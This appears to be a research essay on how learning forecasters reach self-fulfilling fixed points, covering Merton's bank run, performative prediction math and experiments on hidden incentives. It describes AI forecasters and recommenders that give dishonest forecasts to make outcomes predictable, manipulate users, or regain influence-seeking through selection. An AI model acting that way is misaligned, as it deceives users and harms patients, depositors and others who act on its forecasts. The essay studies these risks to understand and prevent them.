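# Harmful self-fulfilling fixed points reached by myopic learners

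## The argument that not seeking influence is not enough

A self-fulfilling prediction matches the outcome that follows from making it, and might not have matched otherwise. Programs that learn from data can arrive at such predictions without anyone intending it. A program forecasts something about people, the people react, and the program learns from what they did. After enough rounds, its forecasts may be accurate only because it made them, and the people may be worse off than under another forecast that would have proved just as accurate.

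The standard example comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which imagines a Last National Bank in 1932, flourishing and with much of its resources liquid. Then a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others into joining it, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton insists that the bank was solvent at the start and would have survived for many years without the rumour. Whoever spread it can still cite the collapse as proof that they were right all along, which is why Merton wrote of a "reign of error".

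Merton counted a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if it began as a false belief. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, added the condition that at least some of the people involved fail to see how their own belief produced the outcome. An ordinary learning program fits that description fairly well, because its training data record what happened but not why.

A prediction can also be self-negating, leading people to act in ways that make it fail. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to that road and fill it up. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the difference between self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions to the audience. People cause bank runs by doing what they expect others to do, and traffic jams by doing the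 reverse.

One piece of notation covers both patterns. Write p for the prediction, say the announced probability of a bank run, and f(p) for the true probability of a run once the forecaster has announced p. The function f is the response map. A fixed point is a prediction with f(p) = p, which is still accurate after everybody has reacted to it. For Halley's comet, Merton's example of something that no prediction can move, the response map is flat, and its only fixed point is the plain truth. For a bank the map slopes upwards and may have several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a version in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money:

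f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper announces a 30% chance of a run, the actual probability is about 25%, and if it announces 70%, the actual probability is about 72%, so both forecasts are slightly wrong. Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are exactly right. The bank and its depositors are the same in all three of these cases, and a reader who checked the newspaper's record over many such banks would find it accurate in each.

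### The older dispute over public forecasts

Economists argued for decades about whether an accurate public forecast has to exist. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, thought economic forecasting was hopeless because any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the formal reply came in 1954, from Herbert Simon on election forecasts and from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices.

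Their reply rests on continuity. If the outcome stays within fixed limits and the response map has no jumps, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden leap in the outcome, then at least one forecast comes true after publication. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, the response map is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal on which forecast and outcome agree.

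An accurate prediction may not exist if the outcome jumps as the prediction changes. *Predicting perverse donors*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a donor who asks a charity to predict the size of a gift and then gives one pound more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000. The only accurate prediction is the maximum. If the same donor gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, no accurate prediction exists, because the gift drops from £2,000,000 to zero without ever equalling the prediction. If a donor instead always gives one pound less than the prediction, but never less than zero, the only accurate prediction is zero, even if the donor had already written a cheque for a million pounds. Armstrong worries most about this last kind of case, in which a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast ends up at a point determined by the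 feedback loop, regardless of how generous the donor originally was.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. However, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that breaks in the response map matter less than they seem to if the forecaster may randomise. Suppose that a road jams whenever the announced chance of a jam is below 50%, and stays clear otherwise. No single announcement is accurate. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 50% will see jams about half the time, and will be right on average to within a percentage point. Perdomo proved that learning algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that are accurate on average in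 this sense, however people respond, as long as outcomes lie within fixed limits.

Perdomo also showed that a forecast can pass every such test of accuracy and still have the largest error of any available forecast. For example, if an event's probability always equals whatever the forecaster announces, every announcement is a fixed point. Announcing 50% makes the outcome as unpredictable as a coin toss, while announcing 0% or 100% would have made it certain.

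Accurate forecasts usually exist, in some sense, but the forecaster still has to find one. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know the whole response map, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera objects that public forecasters may therefore never learn which forecast is accurate. A learning program avoids this objection because it can start with no knowledge of the response map and keep adjusting its forecast to the results.

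### Why myopia looked safe

In machine learning, a learner is a program with adjustable numbers. It makes a prediction, a formula scores the prediction against the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. An episode is the activity that the score covers, such as one forecast and its outcome. Developers retrain the model when they repeatedly fit it to new data and deploy it again. If the previous version of the model helped produce those data, the process forms a closed loop.

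For probabilities, the formula is normally a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. One such rule penalises the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 30%, and says so, should expect an average penalty of 0.21. Understating their confidence by saying 50% raises that to 0.25, and overstating it by saying 0% raises it to 0.30. Another proper rule uses logarithms and, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, underlies the loss that developers use to train large language models. All these rules reward honesty on the condition that the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

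When forecasts affect people, a learner with a long-run score has two ways to improve it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a content recommender that tries to predict what users will click. It can get better at predicting, or it can change who its users are, for instance by driving away the unpredictable ones. The second route is manipulation, or close to it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a myopic learner, whose score stops at the end of the present episode, has no incentive to shift its data in this way, because doing so can only improve future performance.

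Similar reasoning makes oracles attractive. An oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions or making predictions. If it pursues no goals in the world, it seems to have no reason to manipulate anyone.

This hope is reasonable, and much of it seems right as a claim about incentives, although in some designs called "myopic" the learner could still gain by influencing the outcome of its current episode. But the counter-argument applies even to a learner that never chooses an output for its effects.

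### The five premises

1. The learner's outputs affect the data.
2. The learner trains on those data.
3. Such training comes to rest only where predictions match the outcomes they cause.
4. Some of these resting points are bad for people.
5. Nothing in the training signal steers away from the bad ones.

Myopia therefore does not guarantee a benign outcome. The argument does not establish how often myopic learners reach harmful fixed points, which depends on the response map and where training starts.

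None of the premises includes a wish to influence anything, or even an awareness of having influence. In a 2019 online exchange on this point, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a powerful prediction machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, since it would have no special awareness of itself and would model its own hardware like any other object. Abram Demski, whose short story had supplied the fictional machine, replied with a simple case. Someone often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to do whatever it predicts, so their behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine learns this regularity, especially where its predictions worked well as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. This can happen without the machine searching for a self-fulfilling answer.

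How much the outputs affect the data varies widely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra burden can cause the default. A model that forecasts a high chance of death can likewise lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. By contrast, a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which is self-negating and welcome. Despite the example of the perverse donors, Armstrong thinks that most real outcomes are not so sensitive to predictions, and that the clear political cases tend to be ones where the outcome was already close. The exceptions Armstrong worries about are forecasts that suggest a new course of action, as when an owner hears that next year's profit will be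 zero and closes the company. This seems like a fair limit on the argument, because a learner has little opportunity to go wrong in this way where the response map is nearly flat.

The loop may also be absent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, points out that a language model's own predictions have never influenced the historical text on which it trains. The second premise is therefore false for a model that is trained once and then left unchanged. It starts to become true when a close predecessor has helped write the training data, or when developers retrain the model on what its users did next.

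According to the premise about resting points, training can stop only where the forecast matches the frequency of runs that follows from announcing it. In the newspaper example, a learner that announces 70% sees runs about 72% of the time, so training pushes its forecast up. Training may never settle, particularly if the response is strongly self-negating, and the premise does not assume that it will. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures that hold the outcome fixed while improving the prediction lead to fixed points or close to them, and that the choice among fixed points depends on accidents such as the starting values. They count this as a possible safety advantage, since the predictions are honest and the system does not pick its fixed point to serve any goal. This is an advantage over a system that does pick, but it does not protect the depositors if the starting values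 happen to lead to 90%.

People can have reason to act on a forecast even when it is plainly bad for them, as a stock-market example from Hubinger and colleagues shows. A model predicts that a share will fall, holders sell, and the share falls. Nearly all of them would have preferred a rise, but anyone who hears the forecast and expects others to act on it still does better by selling. Merton's depositors were in the same position. People can therefore recognise a bad fixed point and still be unable to leave it one at a time. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) argue that in medicine, even accurate forecasts can lead to harm when experts act on them. Deciding what should count as harm, and compared with what, is harder than the bank example suggests.

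The argument depends most on its last premise, and the newspaper example shows why that premise is plausible. The average squared penalty is 0.09 at both the 10% and the 90% fixed points. The forecaster gets the same score whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail, so even a learner that could compare the two fixed points would have no reason to prefer either based on the score. A learner that never considers its influence does not make the comparison at all. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken such fixed points to echo chambers, because the data a model collects there never count against it, even if another model would have done better on the data its own predictions would have produced.

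Krueger and colleagues, who set out the hope for myopia, also note in a footnote that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. They distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, and often prefer the former because people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments. But a learner whose incentive to manipulate has been removed is then indifferent to what preferences people end up with, and the fifth premise requires only this indifference.

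Merton gave an example of this from the labour movement. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers did take work from employers whose regular staff were on strike, and each instance seemed to confirm the belief. In industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which was evidence against the belief. A union that kept excluding Black workers would never have collected that evidence, however carefully it observed the results of its own rule.

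## What "myopic" can mean

A learner can be myopic by ignoring the future or by ignoring its own influence, and the two are easy to confuse. The 2023 post *Non-myopia stories* uses the word for a model that optimizes only for what happens in the current training episode. This episodic myopia still leaves a lot of room for influence. When a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, the forecast and the run belong to the same episode, so an episodically myopic forecaster may still choose its forecast for its effect on depositors.

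Three forecasters can all be episodically myopic and still behave quite differently:

- A score-maximiser works out how each possible forecast would change the outcome, then announces whichever one has the best expected score.
- A stop-gradient forecaster also models its effect, but uses this knowledge only to correct the forecast. Whenever it improves a forecast, it treats the outcome as given, although the forecast helped to cause it.
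- A forecaster with no model of its effect announces a number, observes what happens, and moves its next number towards the result.

The stop-gradient forecaster and the forecaster with no model of its effect are both influence-blind learners, because neither ever picks a forecast for what it will do to the outcome. To reach a fixed point, the forecaster with no model of its effect has to publish, wait and retrain, perhaps many times. The stop-gradient forecaster can work through the same steps before it publishes anything. It calculates that a forecast of 70% would lead to 72%, then that 72% would lead to 74%, and continues until it reaches 90%.

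In a 2023 post on stop-gradients, Treutlein and Hudson describe this calculation as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part matches the prediction to the oracle's beliefs, and the other updates the beliefs to account for the prediction. Every equilibrium of this game is a fixed point. A model that has learned to reason about its readers in this way could make self-fulfilling predictions even if developers train it only once, on old data, so the learner may not need to train on data it has helped to produce.

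### Optimal and stable forecasts

Research on performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict, has separate terms for the models these forecasters end up with. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A deployed model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that the deployed model produces. As *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, a stable model shapes the data so that its own predictions look optimal in hindsight, and anyone who retrains it on those data gets the same model.

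For a single forecast, write L(p, q) for the expected penalty when the forecaster announces p and the true probability is q. Then:

- p is performatively optimal if it minimises L(p, f(p));
- p* is performatively stable if p = p* minimises L(p, f(p*)).

The definition of stability holds f(p*) fixed while p varies. Treutlein and Hudson prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, where only the true probability gets the best expected score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. If p* is accurate, no other forecast has a better expected score against f(p*). Conversely, if no other forecast does better, p* must equal f(p*), because otherwise forecasting f(p*) would score better.

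*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the framework to language-model systems whose updates change their own future training data, and describes stability as a meaningful target for such systems and for public policy. Stability is a reasonable target for someone who wants estimates that stay valid after deployment, but a stable forecast can still be harmful, like the newspaper's 90% forecast of a bank run.

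### The same penalty, differentiated in two ways

The two kinds of forecaster can use an identical scoring rule. What separates them is the order of two steps in the calculation.

Training relies on a gradient, which gives the rate at which a small change in the forecast would change the penalty. Take the squared penalty again, also known as the Brier score: (p − y)², where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. An influence-blind learner waits for the outcome and then takes the gradient of the penalty it received, which is 2(p − y). Averaged over the outcomes that follow from announcing p, this comes to

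2(p − f(p))

The average gradient is zero only at a fixed point. The learner differentiates before it averages, treating each recorded y as a constant, so the gradient leaves out p's effect on y.

A score-maximiser averages first. The average penalty for announcing p is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which is the performative risk, and its gradient is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response map, or how far the true probability moves when the forecast moves a little. The first term is the same as before and pulls the forecast towards accuracy. The second is there only because the forecast affects the outcome, and it vanishes if the slope is zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from steering as two mechanisms in performative prediction, and the two terms correspond to them fairly directly.

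Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The event has a 20% chance if the forecaster announces 0%, and a 70% chance if it announces 100%. An influence-blind learner that starts by announcing 0% sees the event happen 20% of the time, so it raises its forecast. When it announces 20%, the event happens 30% of the time, and when it announces 30%, the event happens 35% of the time. It ends at 40%, where forecast and frequency agree. Its expected loss there is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24.

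For the score-maximiser, the two terms of the gradient add up to 0.1 whatever the forecast. Lowering the forecast therefore always reduces the expected loss, and the score-maximiser ends up announcing 0%. The true probability is then 20%, and the expected loss is 0.20. Of this, 0.04 is the penalty for being wrong by 20 percentage points, and 0.16 comes from the remaining uncertainty about an event with a 20% chance. At the fixed point, the forecast is accurate and the expected loss is 0.24, all from uncertainty. The score-maximiser's false forecast has a lower expected loss because it makes the outcome easier to predict, which more than offsets the penalty for inaccuracy.

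If the event is a bank failure, the influence-blind learner is worse for people, because its honest 40% forecast leaves the bank twice as likely to fail as the dishonest forecast of 0% would. The score-maximiser is worse if the event is a patient's recovery, since its forecast halves the patient's chances. So an influence-blind forecaster is not always the safer choice, even though its forecasts are more honest.

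### Why a proper scoring rule does not secure honest reports

Choosing a different strictly proper scoring rule can't always prevent false forecasts like the 0% one. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every such rule, there are response maps with a single fixed point where some inaccurate forecast scores better than the fixed point. This is true even if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome.

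They also showed that if the response map comes from a reasonably smooth random distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between certainty and impossibility is performatively optimal. For example, under the Brier score, the accuracy term of the gradient is zero at a fixed point, which leaves f′(p)(1 − 2p). This is zero only if the forecast has no marginal influence there or the fixed point is exactly 50%. At any other fixed point, a score-maximiser can gain by moving its forecast slightly away from the honest one.

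How dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be depends on how much forecasts influence the outcome. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event can be wrong by at most half the steepest slope of the response map. With a slope of 0.5, the error can be up to 25 percentage points, compared with 20 in the example above. Oesterheld and colleagues checked their limits numerically on straight-line response maps and found that the worst errors reach the limit for slopes up to 0.5. On steeper lines the worst errors shrink, because the outcome follows the forecast so closely that almost any forecast comes nearly true.

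They then ran a simulation with five possible outcomes instead of two. They generated 1,000 random linear response maps, abandoned 52 that took more than two minutes to solve, and compared the best-scoring forecast with the true probabilities in the other 948. The average straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities was 0.100, which is about the error from overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by the same amount. In a quarter of the runs the error was above 0.138. These are toy models, and nobody knows what slopes real forecasters face, but the errors are too large for a user to ignore.

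For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can partly fix the problem with a proper scoring rule that brings the best report as close to the truth as desired. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half, and a model trained on the rule might forecast poorly wherever the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves this accuracy has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no rule achieves it, and some error remains that grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

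Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a medical example in which the score-maximiser's forecast is about as harmful as it could be. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger the care. Its expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold, because most of the patients would then live. A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent would instead keep moving back and forth across the threshold, since no forecast is accurate. Some patients would get the care and others would not, which is a bad way to allocate care, but fewer would die than under the best-scoring forecast.

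### How influence-seeking can return

If score-maximising is the problem, developers might simply avoid training a model through the effects of its own predictions. Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit those effects anyway:

- The model may carry out a search of its own, by design or because it learned to, and choose the prediction with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent may select among models, such as competition between companies.
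- A model that has trained only on historical data may generalise in an unexpected way once its predictions can change the outcome.
- Developers may build powerful models by a process that does not use gradient updates.

Treutlein and Hudson show that a routine choice of algorithm can be enough to make training reward a forecast's influence on its own outcome. Their result that training ignores this influence depends on differentiating the score of an outcome that has already occurred. Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, instead try various outputs and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. If each forecast has had the chance to affect its own outcome, the method favours forecasts that made their outcomes easy to predict.

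A learner can exploit its influence without modelling it. A program might keep a table of the average penalty that each possible forecast has received. With the response map f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, these averages will approach 0.20 for a forecast of 0%, 0.24 for 40% and 0.30 for 100% after enough trials. The program then picks the lowest entry and announces 0%, just as the score-maximiser does, although it contains no representation of readers, banks or itself. To be influence-blind, a learner must therefore not only lack a model of its effect but also improve its forecasts by comparing them with observed outcomes, rather than by comparing the scores of different forecasts.

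Selection between models can have a similar effect over longer periods. Krueger and colleagues tested this with two simple environments, which they call unit tests. Each lets the learner do worse now in order to do better later, and the learner passes if it does not take that option. They call an incentive "revealed" to a learner if enough training would teach the learner to act on it, and "hidden" if no amount of training would. Unlike the bank example, these tests concern influence on later episodes, so a learner that fails has lost its episodic myopia.

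In the supervised-learning test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction in any one round is zero for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be zero in the next round. In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The training procedure gives no weight to future reward, so a myopic agent should defect every time.

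Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning in which an outer procedure adjusts the learners while they train. It trains many learners at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. The scoring formula did not change, but learners in large populations often failed. Failures were more common in larger populations (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000) and with shorter intervals between replacements.

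Failures occurred even when the outer procedure ran after every step and judged each learner on that step alone, so the fact that it usually looks further ahead than the learners cannot fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer procedure also picks up a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, and so is benefiting from that earlier cooperation. If one agent in a cooperating population switches to defection, it gets the top score for one round. In the next round, its earlier defection gives it the worst score, and it becomes the first candidate for replacement.

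To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues tried an outer procedure that rewarded the total over several steps, and found cooperation only when that total covered more than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, with no outer procedure and no weight on the future. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled into cooperating most of the time, and it still did so in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, its estimate for cooperation came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, which made cooperation look better than it was in any given round. To get this result, they had to give the agent an artificial memory of defecting against its own defection and make its first round follow a cooperative move. Without that start, every agent learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that the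 failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how common the failure would be.

Their third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article raised their interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked the first article it showed them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 learners and selecting the most accurate every ten steps. Selection improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift sooner and further and changed the mix of users more quickly. The selected recommenders caused less change than the plain ones at low accuracy, and more only above about 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly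 strong learners could take advantage of the chance to influence users.

The simulated user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the environment, and that meta-learning affected only its speed and extent. The comparison is therefore evidence that selection can bring influence-seeking back. It also illustrates the limits of removing influence-seeking, because the plain recommender changed its users too, without any incentive to do so.

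One proposed way to prevent failures is to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a sacrifice goes to whichever learner arrives next. With rotation, the learners behaved almost like plain learners in both unit tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in the smallest population with the shortest interval. Rotation did not work in the recommender, where the copies drifted apart, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

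Ordinary engineering might have some of the same effect as population-based training. Treutlein and Hudson note that an automated search over training settings would favour learning algorithms that exploit their influence if it judged each setting by the loss accumulated over an episode. *Non-myopia stories* extends the point to engineers who adjust a training set-up by hand and keep whatever performs best, but expresses doubt about whether such weak selection is enough. It also describes a failure that needs no selection between models. Suppose a human judge scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. A model can then score well by forecasting user growth and choosing features to maximise it. The model is rewarded within the episode but has learned to plan for consequences well beyond it.

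### What past data leave undecided

Hudson's point about generalisation is harder to test in advance, because the relevant behaviour does not appear in training. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns from historical data. Its predictions cannot affect outcomes that have already happened, so the response map is flat for every training example. On a flat map the steering term is zero, so a score-maximiser gives the same answers as an influence-blind forecaster, and a developer could not distinguish them by their training losses. Their answers differ only after deployment, when people start to react to the predictions.

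Rubi and Johannes see some reason for optimism because reporting estimates is simpler than maximising a score. Both require estimating the probabilities, but a score-maximiser must also work out what to announce, which gains it nothing during training. Training might therefore favour a model that just reports its estimates. Such a model could still account for its readers' reactions and arrive at a fixed point, as the stop-gradient forecaster does, but it would not choose between fixed points to improve its score. Rubi and Johannes think it is at least plausible that training an oracle usually produces episodic myopia. They consider complete blindness to consequences unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely.

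Language models show how one system can be myopic in one respect and far-sighted in another. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post, considers models that learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Doing this well can require looking further ahead, since predicting the next move in a chess game may involve working out several moves after it. In a transformer, the network design behind these models, later predictions can also use computation done for earlier ones, so training shapes the earlier computation partly to improve later predictions. The model may therefore predict an easy word slightly less accurately while it does computation that helps with a hard word later.

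Developers could in principle prevent that preparation by placing stop-gradients inside the network, so that training no longer shapes earlier computation to help later predictions. The same post reports informal experiments with this method. The loss of performance was minimal at 117 million parameters but grew with model size up to 1.5 billion, though the post gives no figures. If the pattern holds at larger scales, developers would sacrifice more performance for this sort of myopia as models grow.

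But a model of this kind has no incentive to steer text that was written without it. Predicting a word that would make the rest of the document easier to predict doesn't help, because the document's next word is already fixed.

Reinforcement learning adds another stage, where rewards can be short-sighted. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers on tasks in which a model gathers observations before it settles on an answer. Models rewarded only for immediate progress behaved most like a method that looks one step ahead, while models rewarded for the final outcome came closest to full planning. In this setting, a myopic reward produced roughly the myopic behaviour that its designers would expect. But the experiment did not test whether a model would change the outcomes on which its score depends.

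The unit tests of Krueger and colleagues would be awkward to run on a finished language model because they evaluate a training procedure rather than a trained model. A tester could instead explain the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt, but a model that cooperated might only be imitating how people play, and a slightly different prompt might change the result. It would be more informative to train the model further on the myopic reward and see whether it learned to cooperate with its future self.

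The distinction already matters for AI forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes language models that developers train by reinforcement learning on proper scores such as the Brier score. One such system, *AlphaBet* (2026), trains on questions whose answers are already known. Its forecasts cannot change those answers, so the training does not reward influence, but it also provides no evidence about what the model would do if its forecasts could affect the outcomes.

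Training on live questions could change the incentive, depending on how the forecasts are published and scored. Many of these systems use GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If developers publish one sampled forecast and score the whole group against the single outcome that follows, no forecast gains an advantage over the others by having influenced that outcome. But if each forecast goes to a different audience and brings about its own outcome, those that make their audiences more predictable will tend to score higher and be reinforced.

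## How a learner that ignores its influence comes to rest

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a learner that ignores its influence can stop changing its forecast only at a fixed point. At any other forecast, it would have expected a better score from announcing the frequency that followed. But a response map can have several fixed points, and the learner may not reach any of them.

To see where the learner goes, Treutlein and Hudson work out how it updates its forecast. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q, with higher scores being better. Treutlein and Hudson start from a known result by Gneiting and Raftery, that every strictly proper score has the form

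S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where G is a curve that bends upwards and g is its slope. G(p) is the score that an honest forecaster expects when the true probability is p. S(p, q) is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so a forecaster who announces anything other than q expects a lower score.

The learner moves p in whichever direction raises S(p, q), treating q as given. When it differentiates with respect to p, the slope of G cancels against −g(p), and only g′(p)(q − p) is left. Since the true probability is in fact f(p), the average update is proportional to

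g′(p)(f(p) − p)

The factor g′(p) measures how sharply the curve bends. It is positive for the usual scores, so a learner that takes small steps raises its forecast whenever the event happens more often than announced, and lowers it whenever the event happens less often. The factor is always 2 under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a forecast of 50% and about 101 at 1%. Switching between these scores changes how fast the learner moves, but not where it ends up.

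### Attracting and repelling fixed points

A fixed point is attracting if a learner returns to it after a small disturbance, and repelling if the disturbance grows. If the forecast differs from a fixed point p* by a small error e, the outcome differs from p* by about f′(p*)e, where f′(p*) is the slope of the response map at p*.

Full retraining replaces the forecast with the frequency that it brought about, so the new error is f′(p*)e. The error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1. A learner that takes gradient steps of size α ends up with a new error of

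e × [1 − αg′(p*)(1 − f′(p*))]

If the slope is below 1, the factor in brackets is also below 1, and a small enough α keeps it above −1, so the error shrinks. This holds however negative the slope is. If the slope is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every α, and the learner moves away from the fixed point.

Gradual learners can therefore settle at fixed points where full retraining can't. Suppose a traffic service announces the chance of a jam, and drivers avoid the road so strongly that f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, with the result kept between 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 50%, and the slope there is −1.5. A service that starts at 52% and retrains fully on each round's results will announce 47%, 54.5%, 43%, 60%, 35%, 73% and 16%, then alternate between 100% and 0% forever. If it instead uses gradient steps with α = 0.1 and the Brier score, it halves its distance from 50% each round, announcing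 51%, then 50.5%, and so on.

In the example of the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, the slope is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. All three forecasts are accurate, but a newspaper that starts at 60% stays there only as long as nothing disturbs it. If it starts a little lower, it ends at 10%, and if it starts a little higher, it ends at 90%.

### One committee, two outcomes

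A simpler map shows how much can depend on the start. A forecaster announces the chance that a committee of three will meet. The meeting needs at least two members, and nobody wants a wasted journey, so each member independently turns up with a probability equal to the announced chance. The probability of a meeting is then

f(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope is 6p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle, so 0 and 1 are stable and 1/2 is unstable.

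A forecaster who starts at 0.45 and retrains on each round's frequency will announce about 0.425, 0.389, 0.336, 0.263, 0.171 and 0.077, and will be below 0.001 two rounds later. One who starts at 0.55 will announce about 0.575, 0.611, 0.664, 0.737, 0.829 and 0.923, and will then approach 1. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which the learner converges to it. Here the basin of 0 is everything below one half, and the basin of 1 is everything above it. Small gradient steps lead to the same fixed points. Full retraining can't cross one half in this example because the map from forecast to frequency is increasing, so a forecast below one half always leads to a frequency below one half.

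The expected Brier penalty at a fixed point is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. The forecaster who predicts that the committee will never meet and the one who predicts that it always will are both correct, so neither ever sees an error that would prompt a change. The members are equally willing in both cases. The only difference is ten percentage points in the first forecast, which might have come from a few cancelled meetings before the forecaster was hired.

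### When the learner sees only single outcomes

So far the learner has observed the exact frequency f(p). A real forecaster sees only whether each meeting took place, so luck also plays a part. A natural method is to announce the share of past meetings that went ahead. This is close to the "backwards-facing" oracle Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2018, which chooses the forecast that would have done best on the outcomes so far. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if a gradient-trained version of this oracle converges to a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, that forecast is a fixed point.

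Mathematicians have studied the averaging forecaster as the generalised Pólya urn. An urn holds red and black balls, and whenever somebody draws one, they put it back with another of the same colour. In the generalised version, the chance of drawing red is some function of the share of red balls. If red balls stand for events that happened, that function is the response map. *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (2021) states that, for a smooth function, the share converges with probability 1 to a fixed point where the function's slope is at most 1. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) notes that this remains true if the count starts with a few invented draws.

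So a forecaster who starts with an invented record of one meeting held and one cancelled, and so announces 50%, will eventually announce something close to 0% or 100%. The two outcomes are equally likely because the committee's map is symmetric. The early meetings matter most, and they can lead two identical forecasters with identical committees to opposite extremes. If the first meeting goes ahead, the forecaster announces 67% and the next meeting has a 74% chance of being held, whereas if the first is cancelled, the figures are 33% and 26%.

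According to *Large deviations for Generalized Polya Urns with arbitrary urn function* (2014), the share in urns of this kind can end at any point where the map crosses the diagonal from above to below, but at no point where it crosses from below to above. A newspaper that announced the share of past runs could therefore end at either 10% or 90%, depending on chance, but not at 60%.

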